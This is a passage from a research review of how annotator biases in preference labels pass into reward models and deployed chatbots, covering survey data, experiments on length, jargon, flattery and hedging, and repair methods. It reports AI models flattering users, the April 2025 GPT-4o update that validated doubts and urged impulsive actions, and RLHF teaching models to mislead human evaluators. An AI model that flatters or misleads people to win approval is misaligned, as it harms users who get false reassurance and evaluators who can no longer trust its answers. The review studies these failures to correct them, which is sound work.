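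### Pay, time limits and guidelines

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025, describes the conditions in which Americans do this work. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers for it and interviewed 15 of them.

The median respondent earned $15 an hour, a quarter less than the lowest rate in the earlier cost table. That figure overstates their pay, because two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% got paid for waiting. Employers set an expected time per task for 69% of respondents, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear.

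A rater at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to judge whether a video broke the rules, though the video could last three hours. A former worker on the platform Outlier had five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback. Nobody can check an essay's facts in that time, so the worker has to go by what is quick to see, such as length, layout and tone. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also report that in late 2024 Google stopped encouraging raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, and asked them to rate the parts they understood instead.

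These percentages don't describe American annotators in general. The organisers piloted the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. The interviewees volunteered. In the invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, the organisers said the results would help worker organisations build "worker power". People with complaints were presumably more likely to respond. Many respondents also do other jobs, such as rating search results or moderating content, and it isn't clear how many give preference labels.

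The summary also sometimes overstates the data. It says that 87% of respondents regularly get tasks they lack training for, but 37% of respondents said this happened only "sometimes", meaning at least once a month.

Nobody measured how the time limits affected the labels, so the survey is best used as evidence that such conditions exist at several large vendors. Experiments are needed to determine whether these conditions bias labels.

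### Confident answers hide errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the most useful of these experiments in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave five language models the same kinds of tasks (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to questions) but varied the style instructions, which the annotators never saw. They told the models to answer in a cautious and uncertain way, in an authoritative and persuasive way, in simple words as if to a child, or in technical language.

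Crowdworkers then judged 1,500 answers. One group scored overall quality, another marked specific kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers checked 300 answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
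|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers under-reported errors much more when an answer sounded confident. The researchers found errors twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported errors in assertive answers only a third as often. They reported errors in cautious answers at more than half the rate the researchers found, and in assertive answers at less than a tenth of it.

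Complexity mattered much less. The crowdworkers' error rate was 20% of the researchers' rate for simple answers and 24% for complex ones, so technical language doesn't seem to have misled them any more than plain language did.

The researchers' percentages correspond to errors in about 14 of 57 assertive answers and 6 of 48 cautious ones. With samples this small, the true difference between the two styles is uncertain. The instruction also changed more than the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and their errors may have been easier to spot. But the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers on assertive answers is too large for either problem to explain.

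Poor pay doesn't explain it either. These workers earned a median of more than £13 an hour, had perfect approval records on the platform Prolific, and were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they received £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, so at that hourly rate they spent less than three minutes on each pair, which isn't much time for looking things up.

An earlier part of the same study found that factual errors have little effect on quality ratings even when annotators notice them. Different workers rated the overall quality of 900 answers, and Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text had much smaller effects. In the assertiveness experiment, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, so a preference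 label is likely to reward a confident tone both because people like it and because it hides mistakes.

### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two ways of collecting human feedback on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two answers or called them equal. The ratings and the direct choices agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

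This figure overstates the problem. In 45% of pairs, the annotators called the answers equal in one format and picked a winner in the other. The formats gave opposite winners in 14% of pairs, about the same as the 12% for Dsouza and Kovatchev's students.

It isn't clear how much of the mismatch between ratings and rankings comes from the format. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people with a rule that gave half a point whenever only one side called a pair equal. Under this rule, agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others was 62.7%, and agreement between the two formats was 63.1%. Switching from ratings to rankings may therefore have added little to the disagreement already present between annotators.

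Their second result matters more for reading evaluations, because the way people judged answers changed which reward model did better. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5 because human labels cost too much at that scale. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new prompts, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared answers side by side, the ranking-trained model improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When they rated answers one at a time, the ranking-trained model improved it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained model by 5.0.

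So the advantage of about six points disappeared when the evaluators used ratings. It didn't reverse, since a difference of 0.7 points is well within the noise. A developer who both trains and tests a model on comparisons will probably get a flattering result.

Bansal and colleagues found no sign that annotators favoured longer answers. This is compatible with the length bias in JudgmentBench, because Alpaca's answers were limited to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which left little room for padding.

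### AI suggestions and the effort of correcting them

Some developers save money by having an AI model propose a label for a person to approve or correct. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how people handle such suggestions in a randomised experiment with 2,784 American crowdworkers. The workers had to find greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure that the researchers had planted and presented as an AI's, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

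Half of the workers only had to flag wrong figures, while the other half also had to supply the correct ones. The second group flagged fewer figures and missed more of the wrong ones. But they also mistakenly changed fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the first group. This difference in accuracy disappeared after adjustment for other factors. The extra work therefore shifted the labels towards the AI's suggestions without making them less accurate overall, though the same shift would have lowered accuracy with a worse AI.

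Neither a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers nor showing three wrong suggestions at the start made a meaningful difference. The researchers had expected the wrong suggestions to make people more cautious.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. People sceptical of AI caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate, even though they also rejected more of the right ones. The study didn't randomise attitudes, and only 1,230 of the workers had answered the survey about them, so the evidence for this is weaker than for the result about effort. It still suggests a problem for AI companies that have their own enthusiastic staff check an AI's labels.

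The type of error affected whether workers caught it more than any of the experimental treatments did. Workers caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise.

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't say how much the suggestions changed people's answers. Their task, reading emissions tables, also had right answers, unlike many preference comparisons. The result about effort probably carries over to preference comparisons, since there is no obvious reason why people would avoid extra work only in this task. If a labelling tool asks for a written reason only when the annotator disagrees with the AI, annotators will tend to disagree less. NVIDIA avoided that problem in HelpSteer3 by asking for a reason with every score.

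### The annotator's state of mind

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose another source of bias, which nobody has yet measured in preference labels. Annotators who spend weeks reading about abuse and suicide may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over those that suggest practical help. A model trained on their choices would learn to respond to distress the same way.

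Their arithmetic is simple. If a fraction $f$ of labels come from annotators in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$, the chance over all labels rises from $p_0$ to

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f$ at 20% and $\delta$ at 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53 to 47. More labels don't remove the shift. Shared conditions also make it harder to detect, because annotators who work for the same vendor may move together. For $N$ annotators in groups of $n$, with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, the number of effectively independent annotators is

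$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If a thousand annotators are divided into groups of 200, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The same calculation applies to any influence that a group shares, such as a short time limit or a badly written guideline.

These values are all illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured no annotators. They say most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, with little from preference labelling. The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% said their employer offered no mental health support.

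The rest of the framework is a testing plan that lists features of a model's answers to count, such as how early validation appears and how often the model suggests professional help, and makes five predictions. The most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validation grows with their exposure to disturbing material, but only companies with records of individual annotators could check it. The proposed pilot would instead compare three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, on 200 prompts. Because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's training, the pilot can show only whether the counting method works, and even a clear result would not be evidence about the state of human annotators.

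A more convincing study would have the same people judge similar pairs before and after a batch of distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest similar experiments, with ethical review because they could harm participants.

### Error to remove or information to keep?

Developers usually treat disagreement as error, so they train on the majority vote or discard the pairs on which annotators disagree most. The best argument for this is that many disagreements have nothing to do with values. For example, a worker may miss an emissions error because the reporting rules are unfamiliar. Errors played a part in 14% to 24% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined. Vague instructions create more disagreement, since annotators may interpret a word like "quality" differently, and clearer instructions would remove it without suppressing anyone's views. A company may also have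 already decided, for instance, that its model should refuse certain requests, in which case it pays annotators to apply that policy rather than vote on it.

Improved agreement is a weaker argument for removing disputed comparisons, because removing the cases that lower agreement naturally raises it. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the 13% of comparisons with the largest disagreements, kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72.

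By contrast, Zhang and colleagues argue that a majority vote destroys information useful to developers. When a prompt is unclear, a split vote is a sign that the best response may be to ask what the user meant. A developer who wants a model to refuse whenever a reasonable minority sees danger needs to know that the minority exists. Conventional reward models don't capture this disagreement. The ones in this study favoured one answer about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where everyone agreed.

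Keeping information about disagreement also doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used every annotator's vote to train a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On MultiPref, it predicted preferences as well as the conventional model (66.4% against 66.3%). It was also better at identifying divisive pairs, scoring 0.62 against the conventional model's 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing. A score of 0.62 is not impressive, but majority voting is usually justified as giving a cleaner signal, and it gave no visible benefit here.

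Zhang and colleagues' view is more convincing for prompts about taste, style and contested values, while the conventional view is more convincing for prompts whose answers someone could look up. Having the same people label the same items again can help distinguish careless mistakes from real preferences. But annotators who consistently believe something false would repeat the same wrong label, so somebody still has to check the facts.

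Mistakes that annotators share don't show up as disagreement. In the first part of their study, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement of 0.64 on factual errors, where 1 is perfect, and considered it good. When they later checked answers themselves, they found that crowdworkers from the same platform reported factual errors at about a fifth of the true rate, even with no instruction about style. Much of the agreement must have come from annotators missing the same errors.

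## How annotator bias enters reward models and released systems

If annotators tend to prefer long answers, a reward model trained on their labels rewards length as well as quality, and a policy trained on those rewards writes longer answers. The policy's bias toward length can be much stronger than the bias apparent in the labels.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model but judge each answer by its quality $q$ plus a bonus of $b$ for each unit of length $\ell$. The chance that they prefer answer A is then

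$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[(q_A + b\ell_A) - (q_B + b\ell_B)]}}$$

The training loss is lowest when the reward model's probabilities match these, which requires

$$r = q + b\ell + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

More labels make the estimate of $b$ more precise, but neither more labels nor carefully chosen comparisons move it towards zero, because annotators apply the same bonus to every pair.

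Suppose that quality and length are independent and normally distributed, that both are measured in standard deviations from the average, and that $b$ is 0.3. Annotators then pick the longer answer in about 56% of comparisons, a bias that a developer could easily overlook.

The developer then has the policy write 100 answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Researchers often use this method, called best-of-N sampling, as a low-compute substitute for reinforcement learning. The reward has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.3²) = 1.044, so its correlation with length is 0.3/1.044 = 0.287. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning answer is therefore expected to be 2.51 × 0.287 = 0.72 standard deviations longer than average, even though length doesn't make an answer better.

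| Answers to choose from | Extra length of the winner | Extra quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 3.10 |

The bias lowers quality only slightly here, since an unbiased reward would have found an answer 2.51 standard deviations better than average instead of 2.40. But the example understates the problem because it assumes quality varies as much as length. If the policy's answers varied only half as much in quality, the highest-scoring of 100 would be 1.29 standard deviations longer than average and only 1.08 better, measured in the original standard deviations. So as a policy improves and its answers become more similar in quality, length has more influence on which answer is chosen.

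Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for any behaviour $g$, such as length or agreement with the user:

$$\text{change in } g = N \times \text{Cov}\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the share of the policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. With a large $N$, $U^{N-1}$ is close to zero for all but the top-scoring answers, so the result depends on what those answers have in common. RLHF with the usual penalty follows a similar formula. In both cases, optimisation increases behaviours that are more common among high-scoring answers than overall and reduces those that are rarer.

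### Bias that no annotator supplied

A reward model can favour length even when annotators don't. Longer answers are often more complete, so length and quality tend to be correlated in training data. The reward model can measure length exactly but can only estimate quality roughly, so it predicts better if it uses both.

For example, suppose length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, and the reward model's reading of quality, $s$, contains as much error as signal. The best guess at quality is then

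$$\hat{q} = 0.43\,s + 0.29\,\ell$$

The reward model gives length two-thirds as much weight as its direct estimate of quality, although the annotators cared only about quality. More labels of the same kind don't change these weights. A better estimate of quality would reduce the weight on length, as would more comparisons in which the longer answer is worse. Active learning could therefore reduce this kind of bias if it found such comparisons, but it can't remove a bonus for length that the annotators apply themselves.

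To test whether a bias came from people or from a shortcut the reward model learned, a researcher can change only one feature of an answer and have people and the reward model rate both versions. If the altered version scores higher with both, the bias (or taste) probably came from people. If it scores higher only with the reward model, the model probably learned a shortcut.

### An audit with altered answers

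Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran this test for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each question to exaggerate that feature. The flattering answer to a question about the benefits of exercise, for example, began by telling the user how right they were to ask. Because rewriting can change other things too, they had the model rewrite the exaggerated version back into a plain one and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

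The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of reward models and −0.12 with those of people. The four reward models tested, all trained on a public collection called Skywork, disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

Disagreement between reward models and people varied widely around the average. They disagreed on only 12.6% of the list pairs, because both usually preferred the list, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

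Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 training examples from Skywork. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer was labelled better 65.5% of the time, so the reward models' bias toward lists probably came from the labels. The figure for jargon was only 54.4%, and people liked jargon less when it was the only change. The bias toward jargon looks more like a shortcut the models learned, perhaps because technical words are more common in expert answers.

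The percentages may overstate the biases, because a reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score and the study counts even a tiny gap as a preference. If a reward model accurately learned the 54.4% for jargon, it would score the jargon version 0.18 points higher, and that version would win every time if nothing else had changed. The opposite signs of the correlations are better evidence of a problem than the win rates.

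The comparison also assumes that the people in the audit judge responses the same way as the annotators who labelled the training data. For four of the five features, the audit participants had approval rates of at least 99%, judged at most three pairs per study and had to explain each choice. An annotator with a time limit and a hundred pairs to judge may well be more impressed by jargon. Some of the bias that seems to come from the reward models could therefore have come from hurried annotators.

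### Newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models on school maths problems. They compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either similar in length or padded to almost three times as long. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but often picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, sometimes scored padded correct answers below short wrong ones.

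All five models penalised hedging. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that annotators overlook errors in confident answers, though Fein and colleagues didn't trace the bias to any labels.

Other biases have no obvious origin in human judgment. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question affected scores in all five models. Resemblance to the writing style of particular language models also affected scores in all five, although the correlations averaged only about 0.1. These effects may come from the reward model's base language model or from accidental patterns in the data.

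### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to measure than length because agreeing with the user is often right. To look for it in Anthropic's helpfulness data, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then estimated how each feature changed the chance that annotators would prefer an answer. Annotators favoured truthful answers, but matching the user's beliefs was also consistently among the best predictors of their preference. No feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

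A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

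Sharma and colleagues had picked each agreeing answer as the highest-reward one of 4,096 attempts, so these answers were unusually good of their kind. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to everyday flattery, but it matters for training because optimisation searches for such answers. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported a similar problem in trained policies, where RLHF raised people's approval of the answers without making them correct more often.

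In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) doubt that annotators generally teach models to flatter. At Meta, they graded how much the answers in three human preference datasets validated the user's claims. In Anthropic's data, the chosen answer was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

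They call this preference weak, but a preference that looks weak in the labels can still have a large effect on the policy. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won 59% of the comparisons in Anthropic's data. In the length example, a 56% preference for longer answers was enough to make the best of 100 answers 0.72 standard deviations longer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue more convincingly that much of this agreement was appropriate. In Anthropic's data, the gap was 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Yet for those invalid claims, Chatbot Arena had a gap of 23.4 points, and Community Alignment had a small gap in the other direction. They also acknowledge that a reward model could learn that agreement is good in general, even from data in which agreement was mostly rewarded for good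 reasons.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena might be worse because people who label answers to their own prompts may believe the mistakes in those prompts, and so favour answers that repeat them. The Arena result fits this conjecture but doesn't test it, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

They also measured how often reward models favour agreement when the user is wrong. For each question the user got wrong, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of questions. On those questions, best-of-N sampling made the policy agree more as $N$ rose, and on the rest it made the policy agree less.

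A reward model can penalise agreement even when annotators lean towards it in most pairs, because a few comparisons that nearly everyone judges the same way can outweigh many close ones. For a reward model that fits the annotators perfectly, the average advantage of agreement is the average of $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the chance that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is −0.28, so agreeing answers score lower on average than correcting ones.

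### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. They took 1,843 comparisons from the benchmark RewardBench, most of them in standard American English, and used grammar and spelling rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the answer that supplied a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

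All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. Part of the gap may be due to awkward writing rather than dialect, because rule-based translation can produce unnatural sentences. Speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of such translations only about 3 out of 5.

The results for texts written by people support this suspicion. On 2,365 of these texts, each paired with a human translation, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American Language higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most of the texts were tweets, and the researchers scored them without the prompt that a reward model usually receives. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general tendency to score the dialect lower.

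The study can't show whether annotators caused either effect. Annotators have labelled tweets in African American Language as offensive more often than other tweets, so prejudice is a plausible cause. But a reward model trained on little text in a dialect would also make more mistakes in it, even if every annotator was fair.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a released system is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began rolling out in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

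OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) gave the simple explanation that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) was more detailed but more cautious.

According to the second account, the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It also wrote that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

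Suppose, for example, that the main signal lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.2 points and the thumbs signal raises it by 0.6. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.04 points, but at 30% it raises the total by 0.04. A modest change in the weights can therefore make training encourage flattery instead of discouraging it, and two changes that are harmless separately can do the same together.

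OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs ratings, so the release test relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training and would have shared its bias.

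No one has yet proved that thumbs data caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change "may have played a part". The obvious test would be to compare the update with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, but OpenAI didn't publish such a comparison. Memory is another possible cause. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

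The case is also weak evidence about paid annotators. A thumbs-up is a user's reaction to a single answer, not a comparison between answers. OpenAI didn't say what its main reward signal consisted of. If it included annotators' preference labels, those labels may have helped limit flattery. The case does show that a company can train a model on human approval, test it for human approval, and still have to withdraw it within days of release.

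### Retraining on altered pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the biases they had found with further training. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep preferring the other one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, or 6.9 percentage points, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results for the five features varied widely:

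| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

In the new pairs, the feature appears only in the losing answer, so the reward model learns that it is always bad. This works for vagueness, which people also dislike. It backfires for lists, because people often prefer them and the reward models' preferences had already mostly matched people's.

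Agreement with people is also the wrong measure of success if the people are biased. If a repair made a reward model score flattery lower than the average person would, it would count as a failure in this table, although the developer might have wanted that result. The method is therefore better suited to correcting shortcuts a reward model has learned than biases annotators have.

### Giving less weight to suspect labels

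Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, work on the labels instead. Like Liu, Shi and Sun's method for matching questions to annotators, theirs multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability number, $w$. Developers usually fix it at 1, but Horter and colleagues set it separately for each label:

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

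An AI judge estimates $D$, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The threshold $\theta$ and the steepness $k$ are tuned on held-out data. With $\theta$ at 0.5 and $k$ at 10, a label with a $D$ of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.95, and one with a $D$ of 0.8 gets 0.05. When the two answers have equal scores, the label with a $D$ of 0.8 changes those scores a twentieth as much as the other label does.

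They tested this on questions designed to trigger known errors of reasoning, such as the gambler's fallacy. In the main experiment, three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. A policy trained in the usual way answered about 1.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.6% for one trained with the adjusted weights and 42.4% for the model before this training.

Much of the improvement is due to the set-up, since an ordinary reward model should learn the wrong answer almost every time when three out of four labels are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the scores were still far apart, at 47.9% and 82.7%. However, the researchers assigned the labels themselves, so no annotators took part.

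The method also depends heavily on the AI judge. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the kinds of bias that the judge recognised at least 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point for those it could barely recognise. One answer in every pair was biased and the other was correct, so identifying the biased answer also identified the correct one. The developer might do just as well by training on the judge's choices instead of the human labels.

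Horter and colleagues recognise that it is paternalistic to let an AI overrule people's stated preferences, but defend it by arguing that psychologists have established these errors in long-running experiments. That defence is reasonable for the gambler's fallacy, but much weaker for a preference for long or comforting answers, because no experiment can show which choice was right.

### When one correction causes another bias

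A more direct repair is to subtract points for the unwanted feature. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a policy more sycophantic. They haven't tested the penalty, and it requires a detector for answers that endorse a user's mistake. The penalty also doesn't remove sycophancy that was present before RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues found in Claude 2.

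Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations. They find the direction in those activations that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and remove it before the model computes a score. This method reduced biases related to length, hedging and position with little loss of accuracy. It failed for sycophancy because they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other harm.

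Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that successfully correcting one bias in a reward model can strengthen the effect of another. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of 0.3 for length and 0.1 for confidence, and longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.3. Under RLHF, the policy's confidence changes in proportion to 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.01, so it hardly moves. If the developer removes exactly the length bonus, confidence changes in proportion to 0.1, ten times as much, because the length bonus had been offsetting most of the confidence bonus.

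They observed something similar when they trained a small Llama model with length penalties of different sizes. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the harm. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy.

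The experiment is less typical than it looks, because its reward model was one of the newer ones that, in the tests by Fein and colleagues, seemed to have already overcorrected for length. A further penalty was therefore probably the wrong fix. The researchers also chose fixed penalties instead of estimating the length bonus, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from pushing answers to be too short. The rise in confidence looks small next to the fall in accuracy.

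They prove, independently of this experiment, that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can help one policy and harm another, because different policies produce different answers. A developer therefore has to optimise a policy against the corrected reward model and measure several features of the resulting answers, including those the correction wasn't meant to change.

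None of the 30 published repairs that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with all of this evidence. The standard is strict, and missing it doesn't mean that a repair failed. For twelve repairs, researchers showed that the policy improved but didn't check enough other features for side effects. For five, the policy got worse in at least one test.

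## What theory says about choosing which comparisons to label

All of those repairs apply to labels that a developer has already bought, whereas active learning is a way to choose which labels to buy. Statistical theory explains quite precisely how much each label reduces random error. Several guarantees for active learning depend on this theory, but none of them covers a bias that annotators share.

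### The information in one comparison

Most of this theory assumes a linear reward. A fixed network turns each answer into a list of $d$ numbers, called features, and the answer's score is a weighted sum of them in which only the weights $w$ are unknown. The features usually come from the last hidden layer of a language model, which gives 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B, according to Liu and colleagues.

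A comparison depends on the difference between the two answers' features, $z$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator prefers the first answer with probability $p = \sigma(w \cdot z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Let $y$ be 1 if the annotator picks the first answer and 0 otherwise. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the weights is then $(y-p)z$. Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about unknown parameters, is the average square of this slope:

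$$I = p(1-p)\, z z^{\top}$$

The outer product $zz^{\top}$ is a $d \times d$ table showing which features the comparison tests together. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even comparison, 0.09 when one answer wins 90% of the time, and 0.0099 when it wins 99% of the time. About 25 labels on a 99-to-1 comparison therefore give as much information as one label on an even comparison with the same feature difference.

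Close comparisons are the best ones to label only if the two answers' features differ as much as they do in lopsided comparisons. A larger feature difference $z$ increases $zz^{\top}$ even as it makes the outcome more predictable. With a single feature whose weight is 1, the most informative difference is about 2.4, at which the better answer wins 92% of the time.

### Spreading labels across features

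Each label contributes an information matrix, and these matrices add up. A D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximise the determinant of the sum, which minimises the volume of the region where the true weights plausibly lie.

Suppose answers have two features, accuracy and length, and the weights are near zero, so the predicted preference in every comparison is close to 50/50. In some pairs the longer answer is also more accurate, which gives a feature difference of (1, 1). In the others the longer answer is less accurate, and the difference is (−1, 1). With $n_1$ labels on the first type of pair and $n_2$ on the second, the determinant of the information matrix is $0.25\,n_1 n_2$, so the best way to split 100 labels is 50 on each type. The standard error of each weight is then 0.20.

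If 90% of the pool consists of pairs in which the longer answer is more accurate, a random sample of 100 gives a standard error of 0.33, and random selection would need about 278 labels to match the D-optimal design's 100. The design would save no labels if the pool were balanced. It also weakens the length shortcut described earlier, because it selects more of the pairs that separate length from quality.

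The background section of *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem that a D-optimal design also limits the uncertainty about the worst-measured comparison. If all comparisons are close to even, the variance of any predicted score gap is at most $4d/n$ after $n$ labels, where $d$ is the number of features. With 4,096 features, about 65,500 labels would bring every standard error to 0.5 or less.

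Finding the exact best set of comparisons is a hard combinatorial problem, but adding them one at a time works well because each extra label on the same features adds less information. A harder problem is that $p$ depends on the unknown weights, so the algorithm must use its current estimate of them. Liu and colleagues warn that nobody has fully studied how good these approximations are when the reward model is a deep network, whose features may change during training.

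### Rules for the next comparison

The simplest acquisition functions pick the most uncertain comparisons, but uncertainty can mean two different things. A rule based on predictive entropy picks comparisons whose labels are hard to predict, those with $p$ near 50%. A rule based on posterior variance picks comparisons whose score gap is poorly known, whether or not the gap is close to zero. For a deep network, developers usually estimate this variance from disagreement within an ensemble.

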